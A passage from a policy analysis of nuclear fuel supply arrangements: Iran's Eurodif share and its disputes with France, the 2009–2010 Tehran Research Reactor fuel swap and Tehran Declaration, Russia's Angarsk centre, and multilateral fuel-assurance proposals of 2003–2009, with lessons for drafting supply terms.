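Sofidif had a say in decisions on Eurodif's supervisory board, but France did not share the enrichment technology. Arms Control Today notes that this made it hard for the other partners to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new technology. Only French national law governed the plant's operation, so a board vote in Iran's favor would not have stopped France from blocking the export of the uranium.

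A treaty between the British, Dutch and German governments gives them equal status in Urenco and shared access to its technology. Each now has a Urenco plant on its territory, so none can easily leave another without enrichment, though they can block one another's exports to a customer such as Brazil. The IAEA has described Urenco as joint ownership and Eurodif as "drawing rights" on output that the partners had financed in advance. By that description, Iran was closer to a customer who had paid early than to an owner.

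Supplier states have good reason to offer shares without access to the technology. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco and later passed them to Iran and Libya. Owning shares in Eurodif gave little opportunity for such theft. But the more tightly the host country controls the technology and the plant, the more its partners depend on its goodwill. A 1975–77 study for the IAEA, mainly about shared reprocessing plants, had already listed "host country obstruction" as a risk.

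### Who broke the agreement

The court records and later accounts give this sequence:

- Some months before June 1979, Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it wanted. It also stopped paying its bills and the advances it owed as a shareholder.

- In June 1979 Iran's new revolutionary government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. Eurodif's plant began operating the same year.

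- Eurodif and Sofidif started arbitration and had a Paris commercial court freeze the repayment of Iran's loan. The court provisionally set the frozen sum at nine billion francs.

- On 29 October 1986 France announced a settlement over the loan, which the two delegations had initialled but their leaders had not yet signed.

- Around 1990 Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused.

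- At the end of 1991 the two sides settled. Iran got back $1.6 billion, covering the loan and interest, and kept its shares.

Iran argued in court that a foreign state's money was immune from seizure. The Paris appeal court agreed in 1982, but the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and finally decided against Iran in 1989. It reasoned that the loan had financed a commercial plant and that the companies' claims arose from the same project. French companies, including Sofidif, which Iran partly owned, could therefore seek compensation from the loan that was supposed to help secure Iran's uranium.

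The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986) reported the October announcement that France would repay Iran. Nephew and Clawson write that France agreed to this a week after the murder of Georges Besse, a former head of Eurodif, in November 1986, but the murder cannot have prompted the original agreement, which was announced earlier. French officials hoped that settling would lead Iran to help free French hostages in Lebanon.

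The common account, that Europe went back on its word, leaves out Iran's own cancellation and unpaid bills. An article from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, follows this account, saying that the Europeans "reneged" after the revolution and that Iran waited more than a decade for its money. American pressure on France, which Iranian officials blame for Eurodif withholding the uranium, cannot explain why none arrived in the first years, when Iran had said it did not want any.

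The opposite account, that Iran cancelled and France merely held it to the consequences, is also incomplete. Iran's contract expired while the two sides were still in dispute and Iran was still trying to recover its loan. The expiry explains why France owed Iran no uranium under the old contract, but not why France refused to sell it any under a new one. Eurodif sold enrichment to countries that owned no part of it, such as Japan. Iran was under Western sanctions by then, and the refusal was probably political at least in part.

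Iran had no working power reactor in 1990, so it lost no electricity, but it did lose money. Nephew and Clawson date France's payment to 1991. If all $1.6 billion came then, Iran had earned about 3 percent a year on its loan while American prices rose about 6 percent a year. The payment was worth roughly $630 million in 1975 dollars.

Iran also faced claims over its reactors. *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (MEES, October 1991) reported that arbitrators had awarded Framatome and two other companies $716 million for a cancelled power station, nearly half of what France was about to repay Iran. An export insurer covered some of the French firms' losses, so it is unclear how much Iran kept.

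### A shareholder without uranium

The settlement left Iran with the same 10 percent share but without the right to take enriched uranium, which had made the share worth buying. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), the 1991 agreements gave Iran neither that right nor access to Eurodif's technology. Sofidif only took part in the supervisory board and passed on dividends to its owners.

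Iran's dividends also stopped after the United Nations Security Council froze the funds of its Atomic Energy Organization in December 2006 and France declined to authorise the payment. A journalist at the ministry's briefing put the 2006 dividend at €17 million to €18 million. That was a small return on Iran's original investment, but it was the last practical benefit of its share.

Sofidif continued to exist after the diffusion plant closed in 2012. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* still lists it under its full name, the Franco-Iranian company for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, with Orano's side holding 60 percent.

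### The reactors at Bushehr

Iran's two West German reactors, at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, were further along than its Eurodif supply. Iran signed the contract for them in mid-1976 and paid about $3 billion, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. After the revolution it withheld further payment, and work stopped early in 1979 with the first reactor substantially complete and the second about half built. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site between 1984 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war.

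When Iran wanted to finish the Bushehr plant, the German government would not let work resume. As with Eurodif, Iran's defenders begin with that refusal and its critics begin with the missed payments. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. Work had barely begun on the French reactors at Darkhovin, near the Iraqi border, when Iran cancelled them in April 1979. France used their components in two of its own reactors at Gravelines, which started up in 1985.

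Russia agreed in 1995 to complete one Bushehr reactor, which joined the grid in 2011, 35 years after the German contract. Russia supplies the fuel and takes the spent fuel back, which keeps Iran from extracting plutonium. Russia had planned to send the first fuel in March 2007 but held it until December, saying that Iran was behind with its payments. Iran denied this. The Security Council was pressing Iran to stop enriching at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether Russia was holding the fuel to get paid or to add to that pressure.

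Russia has since come closest to being a dependable supplier for Iran. Iran has contracted with Russia's Rosatom to fuel further reactors at Bushehr, but its officials still call domestic enrichment a necessary backup. It would be only a partial backup, because Iran would also have to make fuel assemblies that fit a Russian reactor, and before the 2025 strikes its plants could not have enriched enough uranium for even one such reactor. Nephew and Clawson suspect that Iran also wants to keep a weapons option.

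### Russia's offer of a joint venture

In November 2005 Russia offered Iran joint ownership of an enrichment venture on Russian soil. Iran would have kept the early steps of fuel production, and Russian plants would have converted its uranium tetrafluoride to hexafluoride and enriched it, according to Loukianova in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*. A few days before a Russian delegation was due to discuss the plan in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart enrichment at home.

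Arms Control Today attributed Iran's reluctance about the Russian offer to its experience with Eurodif. The offer did share Eurodif's main weakness, since the plant would again have been in the supplier state. Iran would also have had to send its own uranium there, so it could have lost the raw material as well as the product in a dispute.

Russia turned the rejected offer into a wider scheme in January 2006, when President Vladimir Putin proposed international fuel centres open to any state, including Iran. In September 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan registered the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in Siberia. The centre is separate from the fuel reserve stored at the same site. It owns no enrichment plant but arranges for its members to use Russian ones, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

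Members receive dividends and, as Harvey notes, preference over other customers. In return, they must give up enrichment at home. Russia always keeps a majority, and its technology remains a "black box" to the others. The IAEA can observe the centre's board but has no part in its decisions, so a member that Russia turned away would have no neutral body within the scheme to appeal to.

Russia nevertheless told the IAEA in 2007 that a state that kept its non-proliferation commitments must receive the guaranteed services "whatever changes take place in the international situation".

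### What became of Ukraine's 10 percent

Ukraine depended on Russia for reactor fuel and had considered enriching uranium itself. It bought a tenth of the Angarsk centre on 5 October 2010 for 2.6 million roubles, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). The stake cost less than $100,000 because the centre used existing plants and needed no capital from its members.

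Ukraine's share in the international enrichment centre led to a supply contract. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* reported that in 2012 Ukraine agreed to provide natural uranium for enrichment through the centre, and that Russia would make the enriched uranium into fuel for Ukrainian reactors.

Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 made Ukraine's share in the Angarsk centre useless as a source of fuel. Ukraine ended its nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia that August, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine terminates cooperation with Russia in nuclear power sector*. In February 2023 it sanctioned the centre for fifty years, according to a register kept by BlackSeaNews. The centre's website still lists Ukraine as a member. Ukraine's nuclear operator, Energoatom, has given up all Russian nuclear materials and buys from Urenco and the Canadian company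 Cameco.

Ukraine left because it would not rely on, or pay, a state that had invaded it, not because Russia had refused to serve it as a shareholder. Ukraine had invested so little that leaving cost it almost nothing, whereas Iran had spent years trying to recover a billion dollars.

A host government can also seize a foreign owner's shares. In April 2024 Ukraine decided to do this to TVEL, a Rosatom company that held shares in a fuel plant in Ukraine, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine seizes corporate rights of Nuclear Fuel Production Plant from Russian company* (2024).

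Kazakhstan's experience suggests that the size of a share matters less than the contract attached to it. Besides a 10% share of the Angarsk centre, its state company Kazatomprom owned half of another enrichment venture with TVEL. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) reported that Kazatomprom sold all but one of its shares in that venture in 2020. The sale brought in €90 million, and according to the World Nuclear Association, the remaining share preserved Kazatomprom's contractual access to enrichment. Iran's 10% share of Eurodif has carried no such access since 1991.

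### The consortium discussed with Iran in 2025

On 31 May 2025 American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional enrichment consortium to Iran. Nephew and Clawson, both of whom work at a Washington research institute, sort such proposals into three kinds:

- Iran pays for a share and receives uranium from a plant abroad, as with Eurodif.

- Each member carries out a different step. Iran might convert uranium to hexafluoride, for example, and another country enrich it.

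- Iran hosts a plant that foreigners own and run, and has no access to the technology. Urenco operates this way in the United States.

According to the Stimson Center, Iran seemed willing to join a consortium that would also supply its neighbours, but not to stop enriching uranium at home. That ruled out the first two kinds of consortium unless Iran could keep its own plants alongside them. The third kind was no easier to agree on, because the United States had previously refused any consortium with large-scale enrichment inside Iran.

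Both governments worried about who would host the plant. Iran feared that a foreign host would keep its uranium, as it believed France had done. Nephew and Clawson feared that Iran, as host, might seize the plant and use it to enrich uranium for weapons. They doubted that American inspectors would prevent this, since Iran could take the inspectors hostage. Shared ownership resolves neither fear, because whoever controls the territory can seize the plant. A plant in a third country might have suited both sides better, but Iran would still have had to trust that country to deliver the uranium.

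The region also had little commercial need for a new plant, because its nuclear programmes were either too undeveloped to use more fuel or already had suppliers. Nephew and Clawson regarded a consortium mainly as a way for both sides to save face. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June, before Washington and Tehran had agreed on any version of the plan.

### What to write into a share

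Ownership gave Iran a legal claim that eventually produced money, and for a time it produced dividends. It did not produce uranium. A state that wants fuel from its investment therefore needs separate terms on delivery, and the disputes over Eurodif suggest several:

- The right to uranium should not expire during a dispute. If the contract had stopped running while the parties were in court, France could not have relied on its expiry in 1990.

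- The owner should be able to take its uranium as soon as the plant produces it and store it at home. The host cannot withhold what has already left.

- Any loan should be separate from the plant and repayable outside the host country, where the host's courts cannot freeze it. The host loses its security against an owner that stops paying, as Iran did, so it will probably ask for payment in advance instead.

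- If the owner has promised not to enrich, the promise should lapse when deliveries stop for longer than a set period. Supplier states will resist this term most, because they offer the share in order to prevent enrichment. Without it, an owner whose deliveries stop remains bound by its own promise.

These terms work best between governments that still deal with each other. In a war, an owner can count only on the uranium it has already stored and on suppliers elsewhere. In June 2026 Britain guaranteed a £210 million loan so that Ukraine could keep buying enriched uranium from Urenco, in which Ukraine owns no shares (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 2026).

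## Deciding who delivers first, as in the Tehran Research Reactor fuel swap

Iran paid for its share of Eurodif years before any uranium was due, then struggled to get its money back. A fuel swap creates a similar risk, except that the recipient state hands over uranium instead of money. Making the fuel takes many months, so one side may have to deliver first and trust the other.

In October 2009 the United States, France, Russia and the IAEA, known as the Vienna Group, offered Iran a fuel swap for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran rejected the sequence of deliveries. When it accepted a revised sequence seven months later, the three governments no longer wanted the deal.

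### A small reactor with unusual fuel

The Tehran Research Reactor makes medical isotopes, radioactive materials that hospitals use in scans and treatment. The United States supplied the reactor, which started up in 1967 on uranium enriched to 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). Argentina later converted it to use uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent and supplied that fuel from 1993. The reactor produces only 5 megawatts and uses 5 to 7 kg of uranium a year.

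By 2009 the reactor's Argentine fuel was running low. Iran had enriched its own uranium to about 3.5 percent and could not yet make the fuel plates. According to Crail's *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*, only Argentina and France could make them.

United Nations sanctions did not stop Iran from importing fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, as Perkovich and Goldschmidt pointed out in *Establishing the Right Precedent in Supplying Fuel to Iran* (2009). So a supplier could have sold it for money. The Vienna Group asked for uranium instead, to build confidence before wider talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

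### What each side would have risked

Under the October proposal, Iran would ship 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia in a single batch by the end of 2009. Russia would enrich it to nearly 20 percent, France would make it into fuel, and about 120 kg of fuel would reach Iran roughly a year later.

The fuel from the swap would have lasted the reactor 17 to 24 years, so the size of the swap was based more on how much uranium the suppliers wanted out of Iran than on what the reactor needed. Iran then had about 1,600 kg of LEU, and 1,200 kg was roughly enough for one weapon if enriched further. The swap would have left Iran with 400 kg. Its stock grew by about 60 to 110 kg a month over the following months, and at that rate Iran would have needed between seven months and a little over a year to get back to 1,200 kg.

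The suppliers would gain that time only if Iran shipped the uranium early and all at once. But Iran would then have given up its main bargaining asset in return for a promise. If the fuel came late, Iran could neither run the reactor nor quickly replace the uranium. Iran asked for "100 percent guarantees" and proposed other arrangements. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that Turkey hold the uranium in escrow until the fuel arrived.

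| Arrangement | Iran's main risk | The suppliers' main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, shipped first | It loses three quarters of its LEU and the fuel never comes | They pay for enrichment and fuel-making |
| Simultaneous exchange in Iran | The fuel comes late, but Iran still has its uranium | Iran enriches for another year, then refuses to exchange |
| Several small batches | It loses one batch | Iran enriches as fast as it ships, or stops once it has enough fuel |
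| Escrow in Turkey | Turkey gives in to pressure and keeps the uranium | Iran demands the uranium back early |

Small batches would have met the reactor's fuel needs. At the same rate of exchange, 120 kg of LEU would have brought Iran 12 kg of fuel, enough for about two years. But Iran's LEU stock would have kept growing unless it shipped at least 60 to 110 kg every month.

Escrow divided the risk more evenly, since the uranium would leave Iran at once without passing to the suppliers. But the suppliers would have to make the fuel from other uranium while Iran's stayed in Turkey. A simultaneous exchange would also have required them to use other uranium.

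Three Security Council resolutions also barred Iran from exporting LEU and other states from buying it, so the Council would have had to amend them before any shipment. Perkovich and Goldschmidt thought a swap could set a good precedent if Iran then regularly sent all its LEU abroad to be made into fuel. They also saw a risk that Iran would treat the deal as permission to keep enriching, and perhaps to enrich to 20 percent itself.

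### Opposition in Tehran

Iran had accepted the idea in principle at talks in Geneva on 1 October, less than four months after a disputed presidential election. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's rivals, including the opposition leader Mir-Hossein Mousavi and the conservative speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, attacked the deal. The Stimson Center blames the deal's failure on factional infighting in Iran as well as Western pressure for sanctions.

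The critics had a reasonable case. The government would have given up its uranium and then waited a year for the fuel, and any delay would have proved them right. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Iran's demand for guarantees came from distrust of the suppliers and how much from the government's weakness at home, since either would have led it to make the same demand.

Iran also objected to French participation because it had never received its uranium from Eurodif. The Hindu reported that Iran held up the October talks over this objection. Foreign Minister Manouchehr Mottaki argued that Iran needed little fuel and could deal with Russia and the United States alone. But neither could make the fuel, so excluding France would have left Argentina as the only possible manufacturer. Iranian state television reported that France was no longer in the draft, but diplomats in Vienna said it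 was, and France remained part of the Vienna Group.

### Obama's letter and the Tehran Declaration

In spring 2010 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdogan of Turkey tried to revive the swap. Sarah Diehl, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quoted an Iranian academic who thought Iran's government could more easily win support at home for a proposal from these two leaders than for one from the nuclear powers.

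In a letter to Lula on 20 April, President Barack Obama argued that shipping 1,200 kg of uranium out of Iran would build confidence by substantially reducing Iran's stock. He objected to leaving the uranium in Iran because nothing would then guarantee the exchange. In passages published by The Daily Signal, he recommended holding the uranium in escrow in Turkey, so that Iran "would get back its uranium if we failed to deliver the fuel". He also wrote that the United States would continue to pursue sanctions.

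On 17 May the foreign ministers of Iran, Turkey and Brazil signed a declaration in Tehran. The text, published as the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (2010), has ten clauses:

1. The three countries reaffirm the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the right of its parties, including Iran, to peaceful nuclear energy, including enrichment.

2. They see a chance to begin a constructive process without confrontation.

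3. They expect the swap to lead to other nuclear cooperation, such as building reactors.

4. They call for an end to "measures, actions and rhetorical statements" that would jeopardise Iran's rights under the treaty.

5. Iran will deposit 1,200 kg of LEU in Turkey. It still owns the uranium there, and both Iran and the IAEA may send observers.

6. Iran will notify the IAEA within seven days. If the Vienna Group responds positively, the two sides will settle the details in a written agreement that commits the group to deliver 120 kg of fuel.

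7. Once the group has committed itself, Iran will deposit the uranium within a month, and the group must deliver the fuel within a year.

8. If the declaration's provisions "are not respected", Turkey will return the uranium swiftly and unconditionally when Iran asks.

9. Turkey and Brazil welcome Iran's willingness to continue talks with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany.

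10. Turkey and Brazil praise Iran's commitment to the treaty, and Iran thanks them for their efforts.

Iran had accepted the amount and the escrow that Obama recommended, and it had dropped its demand to keep the uranium until the fuel arrived. But its right to take the uranium back was loosely drafted. Nobody had the authority to judge whether a provision had been broken, so Iran could have argued that new sanctions violated clause 4 and entitled it to the uranium at once. The declaration also left open when the suppliers would own the uranium after delivering the fuel. The later written agreement could have settled both points, for instance by letting Iran recall the uranium only if the IAEA certified that the fuel was late.

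### Why the United States, France and Russia rejected it

The same 1,200 kg was now a smaller share of Iran's stock. A French spokesman estimated that the stock had grown to between 2,000 and 2,400 kg, which would leave Iran with 800 to 1,200 kg after the shipment instead of 400. The upper figure was enough for a weapon. A limit on how much Iran could keep would have remained more useful during the delay than a fixed amount to ship.

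Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20 percent in February. By the SWU formula, reaching that level takes about 90 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapons uranium, compared with 70 percent for reaching 4.5 percent. Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's nuclear agency, had promised in February to stop if other countries supplied the fuel. On the day of the declaration, he told Reuters that the swap had nothing to do with the 20 percent enrichment, which would continue.

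Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, complained that nobody had told him the deal depended on Iran ending its new enrichment. American officials answered that they had raised the matter with Brazil, and that Obama's letter was never meant to set out their whole position. But Obama had recommended the 1,200 kg figure more than two months after the new enrichment began, when Iran's stock had been growing for half a year. The American objections to the deal were sound, but they applied almost equally to the terms in his letter. Amorim suspected that the Americans had not expected Iran to accept.

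The day after the declaration, the five permanent members of the Security Council circulated a draft sanctions resolution. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called the swap a "transparent ploy" to avoid sanctions. Iran notified the IAEA of the deal as promised, but its politicians hinted that Iran would withdraw if the sanctions passed, according to World Nuclear News' *Iranian uranium agreement submitted to IAEA*.

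Russia was less hostile in public. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov welcomed the declaration, though President Dmitry Medvedev had already told Lula that sanctions were almost ready. On 9 June the three governments sent the IAEA a joint reply listing the declaration's deficiencies. The same day the Security Council adopted the sanctions by twelve votes to two, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining.

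The sanctions created another dispute over sequence. If the Council set them aside and Iran then backed out, as it had after October, the United States would have had to win Russian and Chinese support again, but Iran would not ship its uranium if the Council passed them first. The declaration dealt with the order in which uranium and fuel would move, but not with whether the shipment or the sanctions vote would come first. The Council could have postponed its vote for a month or two on condition that the uranium reached Turkey by a fixed date. That would have tested Iran's intentions without giving up much, provided that Russia and China agreed in advance to vote for sanctions if Iran missed the date.

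### Iran makes its own fuel

Iran learned to make the fuel plates itself and loaded its first domestically made fuel into the reactor in February 2012. The suppliers lost the chance to remove the LEU and their control over the reactor's fuel supply. Iran now also had a civilian reason to enrich to 20 percent.

By 17 May 2025, Iran had 45.5 kg of uranium enriched up to 20 percent in fuel assemblies, plates and rods, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Part of it came from Russia, which had sent a fourth shipment of partly made fuel, containing 3.5 kg. Twelve fresh assemblies were at the reactor.

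This fuel became an issue in the American-Iranian talks of early 2026. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, told reporters in March that Iran had stockpiled seven to eight years' supply at the reactor as a "subterfuge" to bring it closer to weapons grade. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association replied that inspectors had tracked the fuel for years. Iran would have had to turn it back into gas before enriching it further, and there was too little for a bomb. She accepted that Iran held more than it strictly needed, but thought past trouble getting fuel might explain that.

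Davenport had the better argument about the fuel. The 45.5 kg contained about 9 kg of uranium-235, less than half the 22.5 kg in a 25 kg batch of weapons-grade uranium. The Vienna Group itself had once offered Iran 120 kg of fuel. Keeping several years' stock is also an ordinary precaution for a buyer with few suppliers.

Witkoff would have had a stronger argument if he had pointed to the uranium Iran had not made into fuel. The IAEA found that in February 2025 Iran held 607 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent as UF6 gas, enough to supply the reactor for around a century. Iran was feeding such gas into centrifuges to produce uranium enriched to 60 percent.

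The June 2025 strikes hit the plant at Isfahan that makes the reactor's fuel, but not the reactor itself, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Some of the finished fuel may have been there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that inspectors returned to the reactor later in 2025 but had no access between the new attacks of February 2026 and early June.

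Iran has since become less willing to deliver first. It sent most of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States left in 2018. In November 2026 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that no enriched uranium would leave the country under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The remaining options would be to exchange the uranium on Iranian soil or to dilute it there, which Iran's foreign minister says Iran offered to do in February. Inspectors would have to verify either one, but Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

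## Choosing a multilateral arrangement, and why the proposals of 2003 to 2009 met resistance

The fuel swap offered to Iran depended on a few governments, as had Iran's share of Eurodif and Brazil's contracts with West Germany. A multilateral arrangement is open to many states, usually through the IAEA, and should protect a recipient even if its usual supplier turns against it. Between 2003 and 2009, governments, companies and the head of the IAEA proposed about a dozen such arrangements. Many of the intended users objected, and at the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 2009, several of them blocked plans for two fuel reserves.

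### Attempts before 2003

The international fuel stock that Congress promised in its 1978 Act never came into being. The first multilateral reserve of low-enriched uranium opened only in December 2010, in Russia, according to UNIDIR.

From 1977 to 1980 governments took part in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which President Carter's administration promoted. They wanted to know whether another way of making and using nuclear fuel would be harder to turn to weapons. They concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently better in this respect, and that technical measures could not make up for weaknesses in the non-proliferation system. They also expected the world to have about 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000. It had 372 gigawatts in 2008, so demand never grew enough to justify large shared plants.

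The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply met from 1980 to 1987 without reaching agreement. The IAEA's 2005 expert group concluded that this and similar efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a state had to promise before it could take part. Governments disagreed over the same question again after 2003.

### ElBaradei's plan and the five options of 2005

In October 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in *The Economist* that only plants under multinational control should process material usable in weapons. His plan applied to the nuclear-weapon states and to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well as to everyone else. He later divided it into three stages:

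1. Guarantee the supply of reactor fuel and, if necessary, of reactors.

2. Put all new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control.

3. Convert the existing national plants to multilateral ones.

President George W. Bush proposed a different bargain in February 2004. Exporters would guarantee fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and would refuse to sell the technology to any state without a full-scale, working plant. Unlike ElBaradei's plan, which would eventually have bound states that already enriched uranium, Bush's would not have restricted them. UNIDIR traced some of the later suspicion of all such schemes to Bush's speech.

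ElBaradei's expert group, with members from 26 countries, suggested five approaches in 2005, which it expected governments to introduce gradually:

- strengthen the existing market with long contracts, fuel leasing and commercial fuel banks, backed by governments

- add international supply guarantees, with the IAEA as guarantor or as administrator of a fuel bank

- encourage the owners of existing plants to convert them voluntarily to multinational ones

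- build new joint plants, particularly regional ones, by voluntary agreement

- if nuclear power expanded greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements, by region or continent

The group wanted participation to be voluntary, but it expected recipients to accept the Additional Protocol and to renounce enrichment and reprocessing for at least as long as their supply contracts lasted. It thought a compulsory system would change the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a system only if the same rules applied to all states and the nuclear powers had moved further towards disarmament.

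### Five kinds of arrangement

UNIDIR counted twelve proposals by mid-2007. One of them, from the European Union, was only a list of criteria for judging the others. Most of the rest fall into five groups.

| Kind | Example | What the user gets | What the user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup promises | Six-country concept, 2006 | Other suppliers may step in if politics stops one | No enrichment or reprocessing programme, and an Additional Protocol |
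| Reserve | IAEA fuel bank, proposed 2006 | LEU from a stock the IAEA controls | Release conditions set by the IAEA |
| Shared plant | Angarsk centre, 2007 | Enriched uranium or a share of profits | A Russian majority and no access to the technology |
| Plant on international territory | German proposal, 2007 | A new seller outside national export control | Release conditions set by the IAEA, and no access to the technology |
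| Full international control | Austrian proposal, 2007 | Equal access to fuel | All fuel trade goes through one institution |

The six-country concept came from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States, the governments whose companies sold enrichment abroad. If a recipient's supply stopped, either side could go to the IAEA. The agency would first check that the cause was not commercial or technical, and then that the recipient had comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force, had no serious outstanding safeguards problem, met safety and security standards, and was "not pursuing sensitive fuel cycle activities". If the case met all these conditions, the IAEA would help the recipient find another supplier, and national stocks of LEU might serve as a last resort.

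The recipient's obligations were much firmer than the suppliers'. Supplier states "should endeavor" to allow exports and would commit only "in principle" not to oppose exports by other suppliers. The concept also did not define "sensitive" activities, so a small research project on centrifuges might have disqualified a state when it needed help. UNIDIR noted that any state able to meet all the conditions could already buy enrichment on the open market.

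Japan offered its standby scheme in September 2006 as a complement to the six-country concept, which it thought too narrow. Governments would tell the IAEA each year how much uranium, conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication they could supply. The IAEA would keep this information in a database, watch for shortages and put recipients in touch with countries that could help. Any IAEA member could join unless the Board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The scheme demanded the least of its users and covered every step of fuel-making, but it relied on voluntary contributions and would not have helped a buyer whom all the listed suppliers refused. The IAEA would have introduced buyers to suppliers but taken no part in negotiating their contracts.

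Germany proposed a way to stop the host government from blocking exports, a power that had made Iran's share in Eurodif so weak. A country without enrichment would cede administration of a small area to the IAEA. A multinational company would finance, build and run an enrichment plant there, using sealed centrifuges that only the manufacturer could open. The IAEA would license the plant and control its exports under release criteria set by its Board, so the host could not withhold a licence. Participants would remain free to develop their own enrichment.

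Germany had difficulty finding a government willing to give up territory for a plant the market did not need. UNIDIR judged in 2010 that existing and planned plants could meet demand for the next two decades, even if nuclear power grew quickly. International status would not have removed the risk of seizure either.

Austria's plan was the most far-reaching. All states would first declare their nuclear programmes, plans and transfers to the IAEA. Later, all nuclear fuel transactions would go through a single institution, and existing civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants would operate only through it. Austria wanted to replace the division between "haves" and "have-nots" with one between states that wanted nuclear power and states that did not. The plan was the most consistent with equal treatment, but it was also the least likely to be adopted because every government that already enriched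 uranium would have had to consent.

A buyer's choice among these arrangements depends on whom it distrusts. Backup promises may be enough for a buyer that fears a single supplier. A buyer that fears joint sanctions needs material that the suppliers no longer control. A reserve can provide this if the IAEA owns the material and the host country lets it leave. Only the German and Austrian plans would have changed who controlled enrichment, and neither could help a state that needed fuel within a few years.

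### The partnership that separated suppliers from users

The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the United States announced in February 2006, divided countries into two groups more openly than any other proposal. In its early documents, only "fuel cycle states" would enrich and reprocess. They would lease fuel to "reactor states" and take responsibility for it after use.

The offer to take back spent fuel was valuable because many countries have nowhere to put it. But the United States could not fully deliver on it until it had developed new reprocessing methods and reactors to burn the products, which UNIDIR expected to take decades. American law also limited the planned repository at Yucca Mountain to 63,000 tonnes of spent fuel, while the country's existing reactors would produce 100,000 to 130,000 tonnes. UNIDIR suspected that the administration used the non-proliferation aims partly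 to win support for reprocessing at home.

The division unintentionally encouraged Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa to take an interest in enriching uranium, and South Korea in a new form of reprocessing, partly because they feared they would soon lose the chance to become suppliers. The United States had dropped the demand for renunciation by September 2007, when sixteen other countries joined it in signing the partnership's principles. The signatories stated that they were giving up no rights.

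### The objection, step by step

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, complained at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2005 review conference about "undue restrictions" on peaceful nuclear trade. South Africa's energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned in 2006 against "another kind of cartel". In March 2009 the country's ambassador in Vienna, Leslie Gumbi, said that supply assurances should carry no precondition that even hinted at giving up domestic fuel-making. Three months later the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China told the IAEA Board that they could not endorse the two proposed fuel reserves or the plant Germany had proposed.

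Together, their statements amount to a three-step argument. A voluntary scheme creates an expectation that states will use it instead of enriching uranium themselves. Suppliers then make this a condition of trade. The states that already enrich keep the right to do so.

The sponsors largely confirmed that the offer of fuel would become an expectation that states forgo national plants. ElBaradei said that reliable fuel would "remove the incentive or justification" for such plants. UNIDIR's 2009 study counted it as an advantage that a state that still built one would have more trouble explaining why and would attract more suspicion. A state with honest industrial reasons for enriching would therefore be worse off once the scheme existed, even if it never joined.

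The evidence that an expectation not to enrich turned into a condition is mixed, because the conditions came first. Bush's speech, the American fuel reserve announced in 2005, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, the World Nuclear Association's scheme and the six-country concept all began by favouring or requiring states that did not enrich. Most of these demands then weakened. The World Nuclear Association removed its condition in March 2009, leaving the six-country concept as the only proposal with an explicit one. Russia had at first wanted members of its Angarsk centre to be states that were not planning to enrich, but in 2008 Rosatom's head, Sergei Kiriyenko, described the centre as open "without any political preconditions".

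The Additional Protocol fits the objectors' prediction better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves states free to refuse it, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria had done so, but the six-country and British proposals made it a condition of help. The United States had also added conditions to existing agreements in 1978, which hurt India and Euratom. Buyers had reason to fear that suppliers would later attach conditions to an unconditional offer. A drafter could address that fear with a clause that prevents changes to the conditions for states already taking part unless they agree.

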